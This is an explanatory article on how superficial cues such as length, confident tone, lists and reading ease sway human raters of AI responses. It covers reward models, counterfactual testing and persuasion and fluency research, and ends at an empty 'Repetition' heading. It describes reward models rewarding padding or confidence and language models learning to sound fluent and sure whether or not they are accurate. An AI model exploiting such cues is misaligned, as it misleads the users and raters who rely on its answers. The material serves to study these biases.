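# Which Superficial Cues Human Raters Reward, as Predicted by Persuasion Psychology

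## What counts as a superficial cue in a rater's judgment?

A superficial cue is a feature of an AI response that sways a rater but can change without affecting the response's accuracy or usefulness. Common examples are length, a confident tone, citations, praise for the user and tidy formatting. A rater is a person who scores or compares AI responses, and a rater's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt is a preference judgment. Developers train language models on these judgments, and public leaderboards use them to rank models.

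Psychologists studied this kind of influence long before chatbots existed. Persuasion research distinguishes attitude changes that follow careful thought about arguments from those that follow simple cues. Related work examines statements that seem true because they are easy to read or sound familiar. If these findings apply to raters, they predict which features raters will reward in place of accuracy, and so which habits models will learn. Testing this prediction requires knowing what raters do and what it means for a cue to sway them.

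### How developers collect preference judgments

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential account of training a model on human ratings. It describes how OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on their results in a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's outputs, producing a comparison dataset that covered about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model reflected the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

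The workforce is now far larger. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites reporting by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has thousands of contractors. One group reads real prompts from ChatGPT users, summarizes what each user seems to want, then rates and critiques several responses (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The instruction guide asks for accurate help and a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so raters who reward style are partly doing what their employer asked.

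Some raters are specialists. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that on December 4, 2026, platforms recruiting for AI training advertised $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance. Others are ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the ChatGPT screen that asks users which of two answers is better. It also describes Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie.

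Paid raters often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference can count as much as a strong one. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### From judgments to a trained model

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a substitute. A reward model is a model that learns from preference judgments to give any response a numerical score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

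P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.6, the difference is 0.4 and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 60% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 11.6 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the dataset.

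The formula does not record why a rater chose A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of two answers to a medical prompt, where the choice does not reveal how much the rater valued caution or concision, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. If A and B were equally good and A won 60% of the time only because of its length, the 0.4 gap between their scores would be a reward for length, and the reward model could not distinguish it from a reward for quality.

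The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. In the standard set-up, the ideal result multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β·r), up to a constant, where r is the response's reward score and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. With an illustrative β of 5, a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7.4. A model that began by giving the two responses equally often would end up giving A about 88% of the time, even though the raters preferred A only 60% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns more generally that errors that look minor in the learned reward can grow when a language model trains against it.

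### A test for superficial cues

To test whether a feature is a superficial cue, a researcher can write a second version of a response that changes only that feature and leaves accuracy and usefulness the same. If raters treat the two versions, called a counterfactual pair, differently, the feature is a superficial cue. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sets the same standard for reward models: r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)), where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if the irrelevant feature had taken the value z. If that feature is length, for example, the model must give the same score at every length. People are less consistent from one comparison to the next, so the standard for them has to concern how often they choose each version over many judgments.

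Researchers run the test in two ways. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed raters both versions of a response and asked them to choose a winner or call a tie. *DynaCF* (2026), which tests reward models, compares one version with a fixed rival response, then substitutes the other version and checks whether the rival now wins. The side-by-side design is more sensitive because the versions differ only in the feature being tested, but it may therefore detect a cue that only breaks ties. A fixed rival gives better evidence of whether a cue can outweigh accuracy, provided the rival is more accurate.

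It is hard to write two versions of a text that differ in only one feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had a language model rewrite texts and found that it corrected typos nearly every time, whatever they had asked it to change. Anyone who compared the original with the rewrite would mistake the effect of fewer typos for an effect of the target feature. They therefore have the model rewrite the text a second time to reverse the requested change, and compare the two rewrites, which are both free of typos. This works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and do not interact with the target feature.

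Changing a response's style sometimes changes its accuracy too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer cautiously and with uncertainty. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers had to check a sample of 300 responses themselves for each type of error to find out how many errors the responses actually contained.

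### Padding, lists and confidence

Changing an answer's length can also change its content, so length is harder to isolate than it looks. One of the sample pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues answers a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The short version lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long version makes the same points in heavier language, but it also mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. Most of the extra text is padding, but the 30-minute minimum is useful information, at least for a reader about to take up exercise. A rater who chose the long version for that detail was rewarding content. A stricter pair would add words without adding facts. Shortening an answer can also remove content. If someone deletes the dosage warning from an answer about a medicine, raters who then choose the original are not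 showing a preference for length.

Whether a list's formatting is superficial depends largely on how the reader will use the answer. Another pair from the same study presents three benefits of exercise in a sentence and then as items numbered 1 to 3. The benefits have no order and nobody will need to find their place among them, so the numbers are decoration. Numbers on the steps for installing a program are useful because the reader looks back and forth between the instructions and the screen. Removing them makes the answer less useful, so the two versions no longer form a valid pair. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) draws a similar distinction for reward models, which should credit bullet points only when the content is relevant to the question. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and treats the proper weight of every attribute, including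 length, politeness and accuracy, as dependent on the prompt and the responses, which implies that no feature is superficial in every case.

Confidence is hard to classify because a confident tone is itself a kind of claim. "The treaty was signed in 1648" and "I think the treaty was signed in 1648" give the same date but tell the reader different things about how far to trust it. Raters are right to prefer the plain statement if the evidence for the date is strong, because it is more informative, but it misleads if the date is a guess. A single pair of confident and hedged answers therefore cannot settle whether raters reward confidence as such. The test needs two sets of pairs, one with well-supported answers and one with poorly supported answers. Raters who respond to earned confidence will favor the confident version only in the first set, while raters who favor it equally in both are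 responding to tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### Correlation, cause and taste

Records of past choices are the cheapest evidence about raters, and they are easy to misread. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset on which several reward models were trained. When one response used a list and the other did not, annotators had picked the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Perhaps the annotators liked lists and jargon. Perhaps better answers simply contained more of both. In the controlled pairs the association with lists turned out stronger than in the training data, and the association with jargon weaker, so the raw record was a poor guide in either direction. (The controlled pairs have a quirk of their own, which the study acknowledges: a feature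 that stands alone is easier to notice.)

Hosking and colleagues found the same ambiguity with assertiveness. Ratings of a response's assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of its quality, but they could not tell from this correlation whether assertive answers are better or good answers sound more assertive. Style control, which adds features such as length to a Bradley–Terry regression, can separate those features from model quality, but it cannot adjust for features nobody measured. Direct evidence that a feature causes the judgment comes only from changing that feature while keeping the rest of the response the same.

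A cue can cause a judgment without corrupting it. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then offers similar advice. A rater might knowingly choose the second for its warmth and stand by that choice. Lambert objects to dismissing such choices as "just style", arguing that style is valuable in itself and closely tied to the information it carries.

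A rater may like a conversational tone for its own sake and endorse that taste on reflection. The tone may still count as a superficial cue by the counterfactual test, which detects whether a feature influenced the judgment but not whether that influence was an error. Identifying an error requires knowing why the feature mattered to the rater. Some raters choose a long answer because they take length as a sign of thoroughness, and they should lose interest if they learn that the extra paragraphs add nothing. A rater who simply likes the conversational tone has no such belief to correct, and will choose the same way after learning that the plainer answer is just as accurate and useful.

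Survey research offers further checks. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that many recorded choices are preferences at all. They list the usual signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, holds when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with the person's related attitudes. A preference for longer answers would fail the rewording check if it vanished when the instructions changed from "more helpful" to "more useful".

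Users may not share a preference, even one that raters endorse on reflection. If the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT had thought at length about how they liked their answers, their conclusions would still have reflected only their own taste. When raters' taste differs from users', learning the raters' genuine preferences does not make the model serve its users better.

### The conditions of rating work

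Whether raters lean on cues depends partly on how they work, and they have little time for each task. One rater of Google's Gemini models told the *Guardian* that the time allowed per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 (the passage is reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Academic studies can allow even less time. For most of their features, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 for a comparison they expected to take three to four minutes, including a written justification.

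Raters also don't always know the subject. Google's guidelines for contractors who evaluated Gemini used to tell them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise to rate it. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that the company stopped allowing this in December 2024. A rater without the relevant knowledge can still tell how long an answer is, how well organized it looks and how confident it sounds.

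Contractors may care a good deal about keeping their rating job, but when they judge advice to a stranger, they will never have to follow it. Their employer can penalize visible carelessness or a breach of the rules. Schwartz recounts that OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating, which also means that some judgments recorded as human were partly made by AI. Visitors to Arena and users inside ChatGPT often wrote the prompt themselves and want the answer, though nobody pays them to check it.

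Checking is the part of rating that takes the most effort. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark specific errors in responses and measured how well they agreed, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The researchers had also planted responses that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time, so inattention does not explain the gap. Raters can see a refusal at a glance, but they have to look up a date in a fluent paragraph to find out that it is false.

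## When do people judge a message by its cues instead of its arguments?

In the 1970s, two American psychologists, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, set out to explain when people examine a message's arguments and when they rely on something simpler, such as who is speaking. In earlier research, nearly every variable psychologists had studied increased persuasion in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in still others. Even expert sources sometimes made messages less persuasive. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed that differences in how much people think about a message explain much of this conflict.

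### The elaboration likelihood model

Elaboration is the amount of thought a person gives to the arguments in a message, ranging from none to close scrutiny of every argument. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this range with a tax reform proposed by the Treasury Secretary. One citizen does research in a library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates their own taxes under the new rules. Another favors the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or rejects it because they find any tax increase unacceptable.

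How much people rely on a message's cues instead of its arguments depends on their motivation and ability to evaluate the arguments. They are more motivated when the topic affects them personally, when they feel responsible for the judgment, or when they have a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. Their ability depends on what they already know, how clear the message is and whether something distracts them. Motivation can't make up for missing ability, so a conscientious rater who knows no organic chemistry still has to judge two chemistry answers largely by their cues.

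In Petty and Cacioppo's model, attitude change follows the central route when it results from careful thought about the arguments, and the peripheral route when it results from simple cues with little thought about the arguments. They expect centrally formed attitudes to last longer, predict behavior better and hold up better against counterarguments. The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and many judgments fall between them. As people think less about the arguments, cues gain influence relative to arguments.

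The model assumes that people want to hold correct opinions even when they rely on cues. Relying on a cue saves effort and is often sensible because experts, for example, are right more often than non-experts.

### Chaiken's heuristic–systematic model

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory at about the same time. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguishes systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule learned from experience. One such rule is that people generally agree with people they like. Such rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, so the theory predicts that people will work through the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

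Chaiken and her colleagues later turned this trade-off into a stopping rule. Readers keep processing a message until their confidence in their judgment reaches a level they consider sufficient, called the sufficiency threshold. Suppose a tidy answer from a reputable website makes someone 70% sure. They would stop there if 60% were enough, as it might be for a pub quiz question, but would read on if they wanted to be 95% sure, as they might for the dose of a child's medicine.

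Chaiken's heuristic–systematic model also allows both kinds of processing at once. A reader can apply a rule and examine the arguments, and their effects on the reader's judgment can add together. Arguments that clearly contradict the rule can override it. When the arguments are ambiguous, the rule can affect how the reader interprets them. Petty and Cacioppo's model also permits mixtures, but it emphasizes that cues lose influence as scrutiny increases. In Chaiken's model, a rater who reads two answers carefully may still give weight to a confident tone, unless the rater finds something that discredits it.

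### The founding experiments

Chaiken tested the theory by having students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. He gave either two or six arguments, and earlier in the interview he had either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Half the students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, while the others expected to discuss a different one.

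Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments moved opinion about 1.7 points further than two did on a 15-point scale, while the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Among the other students, the likable administrator moved opinion 1.4 points further than the unlikable one, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. Each effect was therefore significant only in the group where it was predicted. But when Chaiken compared the groups directly, neither effect differed significantly between them (p = 0.24 for the number of arguments and 0.25 for likability), so the study does not establish that expecting a discussion changed either effect.

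Her second experiment gave firmer support. Eighty Toronto students read either one argument for trimesters from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Among students who believed that trimesters could start only in 1985, opinions moved 4.68 points after the likable speaker's one argument and 2.18 after the unlikable speaker's five. Students who thought trimesters could start in 1981 moved more after the five arguments (3.73 points) than after the one (2.78). This second difference was not significant by itself, but the interaction between the expected date and the message was.

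Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out that a person can notice that a message contains many arguments without thinking about any of them, so Chaiken may have compared two cues. In their own experiment, they used eight arguments each time and varied their quality. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The strong version cited data, such as improved test scores at other universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

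The researchers attributed the proposal either to a high-school class or to a national commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor. They told half the students that the changes would take effect the next year, and the other half that this would happen in ten years, long after they had left. Students who heard no proposal had an average attitude toward the exam of −0.18 in standardized units.

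| Arguments and source | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

For students facing the exam, strong arguments raised attitudes by about 1.1 on average and an expert source by only 0.1. For students the exam would never affect, an expert source raised attitudes by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. Both interactions were significant, though the one for source expertise only barely. The students with no stake in the exam remembered as many arguments as the others, which suggests that they had heard the arguments but had not evaluated them closely.

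Petty and Cacioppo returned to the number of arguments in a 1984 study that also varied their quality. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) report in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that students in that study who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. They suggest that people learn the rule "length implies strength" because compelling messages tend to be longer and more detailed. Argument quality mattered more to students with a personal stake in the topic. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern with magazine ads in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Good arguments for a product had more effect on highly involved readers, and sports celebrities had more effect on uninvolved ones.

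### One feature, several roles

These experiments used the source as the cue, but the model has no fixed list of peripheral features. Whether a feature is peripheral depends on how the reader uses it. For example, a hurried reader may accept the conclusion of an article about tax law because a professor wrote it and professors are usually right, which makes the professor's name a cue. A lawyer choosing an expert witness may treat the professor's standing as direct evidence for that choice, which makes it an argument. Another reader may decide that an article by a professor deserves a closer reading, so the name increases elaboration. A careful reader may also give an ambiguous passage the benefit of the doubt because a professor wrote it, in which case the name biases the reader's thinking without reducing it.

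Researchers can partly distinguish features that act as cues from those that make people think harder by varying the quality of the arguments. A cue should help strong and weak messages alike. A feature that makes people think harder should help strong messages and hurt weak ones, because readers notice more of the weak messages' flaws. The same feature can also have opposite effects on different people. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more about the message but disrupted the thinking of involved listeners.

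Bias is the hardest role to deal with because extra effort doesn't necessarily remove it. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their evaluation of political arguments more than the arguments' quality did. The doctoral dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* starts from the "somewhat unstable results" of earlier experiments on personal stakes. It proposes that a stake in the outcome makes people think even-handedly only if they know little about the topic beforehand, and its two experiments gave this some support.

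A superficial cue can therefore sway even a rater who is thinking hard. For example, raters who prefer the more confident of two otherwise identical responses may have read every sentence and interpreted the doubtful ones generously.

### What makes an argument strong

Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people who think about it have mostly favorable thoughts, and weak if their thoughts are mostly unfavorable. Researchers usually sort their arguments this way in a preliminary test. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this definition protects the theory from disproof. If strong arguments do no better than weak ones among people who are thinking hard, researchers can blame the arguments instead of the theory.

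O'Keefe's objection applies to half of the prediction. The definition nearly guarantees that argument quality matters when people think carefully. But it does not guarantee that quality matters less when they think little, and it does not involve cues, so those predictions could still fail.

Another difficulty is that the usual materials for varying argument quality may mix how well an argument supports its claim with how attractive the claim is, according to an experiment in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*. The Missouri recordings seem to have this problem. The strong version had better evidence, but it also promised a benefit to whole universities, while the weak version pointed to one friend's career. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* finds that some weak arguments in published studies merely described less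 favorable consequences than the strong ones, while others described consequences irrelevant to the participants. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the desirability and the probability of a policy's effects separately to find out which matters.

This is a serious limitation for predicting preference judgments, because a rater's favorable thoughts about an answer don't show that it is true. A false answer counts as a strong message if the rater still thinks well of it after examining it as carefully as they can. More thought makes a rater more accurate only if the rater can recognize the errors.

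### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) rejected the division into two kinds of processing. In their single-process model, cues and arguments are both evidence. A statistic supports a claim if one accepts a premise about what the statistic shows, and an expert's endorsement supports it if one accepts that experts are usually right. The important difference is how hard the evidence is to process. In the Missouri experiment, a brief description of the source came before eight arguments with elaborations. Students with no stake in the exam may have relied on the source because the description was short and came first. If so, a long and complicated account of someone's credentials should mainly influence motivated people, and a short, plain argument should influence unmotivated people too.

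Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model can reply that it already lets credentials serve as an argument and treats elaboration as a continuum. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether a large enough difference in the amount of thinking becomes a difference in kind. Stiff had earlier argued for a third account in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, using a statistical review of the experiments. This account draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's theory that mental capacity expands somewhat with demand, which would let people attend to the source and the arguments at the same time.

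The single-process model has a practical advantage for studying raters because it draws attention to how visible an error is. For example, the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues rarely missed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Irrelevance is a failure of content, but it is easy to spot, so even hurried raters should penalize it.

### Replications

Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten psychological findings at about 20 sites, posed the most direct empirical challenge. One of the ten came from a 1983 experiment in which Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris gave students strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam. Students with a high need for cognition distinguished between strong and weak arguments more sharply than students with a low one. That interaction was large, with a partial η² of 0.17 (the share of variation an effect explains after setting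 aside what other effects explain). FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists the outcome of the repeat as mixed. The 2,365 participants again found strong arguments more compelling, but their need for cognition had no detectable effect on how sharply they distinguished strong arguments from weak ones.

Differences in method may explain part of the failure to replicate. Many Labs 3 measured need for cognition with six questions, and this short scale was less reliable than the full one (0.67 versus 0.87), which makes a true difference between people harder to detect. The advantage of strong arguments was also far smaller than in 1983, so need for cognition had less of an effect to modify. The project's researchers doubted both explanations, because their sample was large enough to compensate for a good deal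 of measurement error and the interaction was no larger at the sites where strong arguments had the greatest advantage.

Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu responded in 2017 with an experiment that compared the Many Labs procedure with a revised one. They found the original effect only with the revised procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated the comparison in nine locations with 1,219 participants. The revised procedure again produced the effect, but a much smaller one. It explained one-fortieth as much variation as the statistical model left unexplained (f² = 0.025). The difference between the two procedures was not significant (p = 0.135), so the revisions may not be why the effect reappeared. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised version, with large samples.

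Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, complain that researchers who report failed replications rarely test competing explanations for the failure. The exchange over need for cognition did this better than most, and a small effect remained. But that exchange concerned only a personality trait. The founding experiments instead changed the situation by giving some people a personal stake, and Many Labs 3 did not test that version of the prediction.

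Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis covered a wider range of experiments on argument quality. Overall, strong arguments had a greater advantage over weak ones when conditions favored careful thought, as the model predicts. But a meta-analysis has the biases of the studies it pools, so if journals favored positive results, its average effect is too high.

Results from other tests differ. In *Social values as arguments*, a 2014 set of experiments on arguments that use one value to support another, an argument's plausibility had more influence on people with a high need for cognition, but the difference was small compared with plausibility's overall effect on participants. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a 2022 trial of messages about physical activity, found no interaction between need for cognition and the type of message.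 With 50 participants, it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the nine-location study.

*The danger of not being typical*, a 2025 experiment on a bank's web pages, bears more closely on AI responses because it varied visual design as well as the strength of the message. Some participants also did a distracting memory task. Strong messages raised the bank's appeal as an employer by 0.64 points, and a typical-looking page raised it by 0.53. The memory task did not significantly change either effect. For general attitudes toward the bank, there was a barely significant three-way interaction between the task, the design and the message (p = 0.048).

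On balance, the evidence supports the predicted direction for argument quality, though the effects are often much smaller than those reported in the early 1980s. The prediction about cues has less support, because the studies in the replication dispute did not test cues.

### A test for raters

The theory makes a prediction about raters that an experiment can check. A cue should influence their choices more when elaboration is low, and the quality of the content should influence them more when it is high. In the terms of the Bradley–Terry model, where the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores, this gives:

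log-odds(A preferred to B) = (a − b·E)·ΔC + (c + d·E)·ΔQ

Here E is the rater's elaboration, ΔC is how much more of the cue A has than B, and ΔQ is how much better A's content is. The theory predicts that b and d are positive. Suppose that a = 0.8, b = 0.5, c = 0.4 and d = 0.8. Suppose also that A has the cue but B has the better content, so ΔC = 1 and ΔQ = −1. At low elaboration (E = 0), the log-odds of choosing A are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so raters choose A about 60% of the time. At high elaboration (E = 1), the log-odds are 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, so raters choose A about 29% of the time.

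Researchers should assign raters to the two conditions at random, for example by varying the time allowed or the consequences of a wrong choice. Comparing slow raters with fast ones is not enough, because the slow raters may have had harder questions. The analysis has to test b and d directly. In Chaiken's first experiment, this gave a less favorable result than testing each group separately. Detecting interactions as small as those in the recent replications also requires large samples.

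The predicted pattern could be weaker among raters than in the founding experiments. Students in those experiments gave their opinion of an exam or a trimester system, whereas raters evaluate the answer itself. Being told to evaluate it may make even hurried raters look at the content more closely than the uninvolved students did.

If a cue influences raters equally whether or not they think carefully, its influence may reflect a settled taste, or a rule they apply alongside careful reading, as Chaiken's model allows. If it influences them more when they think harder, they are probably treating it as evidence or letting it bias how they read, and giving them more time could make the problem worse.

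## Why do easily read and repeated statements seem truer?

A rater who reads two answers in full can rarely check every claim, so they accept or reject some claims based on how they feel. Psychologists attribute part of that feeling to processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read, understand or recall. In many experiments, people judged statements truer when the statements were easy to process. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people tend to judge repeated statements truer than new ones, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

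### From ease to belief

*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) sets out the usual explanation. When something such as clear print or a familiar topic makes a statement easy to process, the reader notices the ease but usually not its cause. The reader then interprets the feeling using whatever assumption about the mind fits the question. People take ease as a sign that they have seen a statement before if they are trying to decide that, and as a sign of truth if they are trying to decide whether the statement is true. In one study, people expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when its instructions were in a hard-to-read font.

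Inferring that a statement is true because it feels familiar or is easy to read is often sensible. People hear widely shared beliefs more often than eccentric ones, so a claim that feels familiar probably has more supporters. A claim that contradicts what the reader knows tends to take longer to read, and a coherent story is easier to follow than an inconsistent one.

Ease of reading can mislead people when its source has nothing to do with truth. Suppose 60% of the true statements a person meets feel easy to process, but only 40% of the false ones do. If a statement had a 50% chance of being true, a feeling of ease raises that chance to 60%. Now suppose an editor polishes every statement until they all feel easy. Ease no longer separates true statements from false ones, so the chance is 50% again, but a reader who doesn't know about the editing will still put it at 60%. Language models create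 a similar problem because they can write smoothly whether or not they have the facts right.

Easy processing also feels good. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) reviews evidence that easily processed stimuli increase activity in the muscles used for smiling. A rater choosing the "better" response may therefore reward ease without first concluding that the response is true. But what readers infer from ease depends on their assumptions, so an easy text may lead one reader to think the writer is skilled and another to think the writer is a simpleton.

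People are more sensitive to changes in ease than to a constant level of it. Schwarz notes that ease has larger effects in experiments where each participant sees both easy and difficult items than in those where each sees only one kind. Raters who compare two responses side by side are in the same position as participants who see both kinds.

### Print contrast and rhyme

Changing the contrast between text and background is a clean way to test the effect of reading ease because it doesn't change what a statement means. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in easy-to-read blue or red, and others were in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the harder-to-read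 statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy ones significantly more often.

The effect of color contrast was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) put it at d = 0.13, meaning that the averages differed by 13% of a standard deviation. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two online studies, one of them preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their plan in advance. Participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. After combining these results with earlier ones, the paper concludes that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

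*The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999) found a larger effect for rhyme in a small experiment. The researchers chose 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and made two non-rhyming versions of each, such as "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each read one version of every saying and rated how accurately it described human behavior. On a nine-point scale, the rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the non-rhyming versions 5.15 and 5.33. Partial η², calculated from the reported test statistic, is about 0.13. All 60 students denied believing that rhyming sayings are more accurate.

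A second study by the same researchers, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), again found that people judged rhyming sayings more accurate. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* describes the effect in that study as barely large enough to be reliable, so the gap of about one point in the 1999 experiment may be unusually wide. *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty* (2020) found a similar effect for phrases that reverse their own word order, such as "all for one, one for all". In three of four studies, with 797 participants in total, these phrases seemed truer than plain paraphrases.

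It is less clear that ease causes the rhyme effect. The students in the 1999 experiment found the rhyming and non-rhyming versions equally easy to understand, so perhaps the effect came from enjoying the rhymes. Winkielman and colleagues argue that ease can influence judgment without producing a conscious feeling, which could reconcile the result with the fluency account. But their argument makes the account harder to disprove, because a participant's report of feeling no difference no longer counts against it.

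### Needlessly long words

Fluency research predicts that complicated language should make an essay seem worse if readers mistake difficulty for poor quality. This would surprise many writers. Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

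In his first experiment, Oppenheimer replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives in excerpts from graduate school applications with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Students decided whether to admit each applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original texts averaged 0.67, versions with a third of these words replaced averaged −0.17, and versions with all of them replaced averaged −2.1. The later experiments asked students to rate the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

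| What made the text harder | Students | Easier version | Harder version | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in application essays | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | f = 0.12 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes, author named | 39 in both Descartes groups | 6.5 | 5.6 | f = 0.18 for both groups together |
| The same translation, author not named | (as above) | 4.7 | 4.0 | (as above) |
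| Original long words in a sociology abstract, against a simplified version | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | d = 0.44 |
| An awkward font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | d = 0.48 |

(Cohen's f compares several groups at once, and by convention 0.10 is small.)

Ratings of the sociology abstract went up when a formula replaced its long words with short ones. This answers the objection to the first experiment that swapping words by formula makes a text clumsy. The objection doesn't apply to the font experiment, which changed no words.

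These results all point in the same direction, but the statistics are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Oppenheimer reports the first result as significant at the 0.05 level, but his test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.09. The correlation between complexity and admission score (−0.24) is significant. The font result is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Students' ratings of difficulty reliably accounted for the effect of long words in only one of the three experiments that varied the wording.

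Oppenheimer also limits the claim to needless complexity. A long word may be the most precise one available, and specialists may find jargon easier to read than a plain paraphrase. Some may also see an author who avoids jargon as an outsider. Stanford students could probably work out what the long words meant, but readers with smaller vocabularies might be unable to or might not try.

### Repetition

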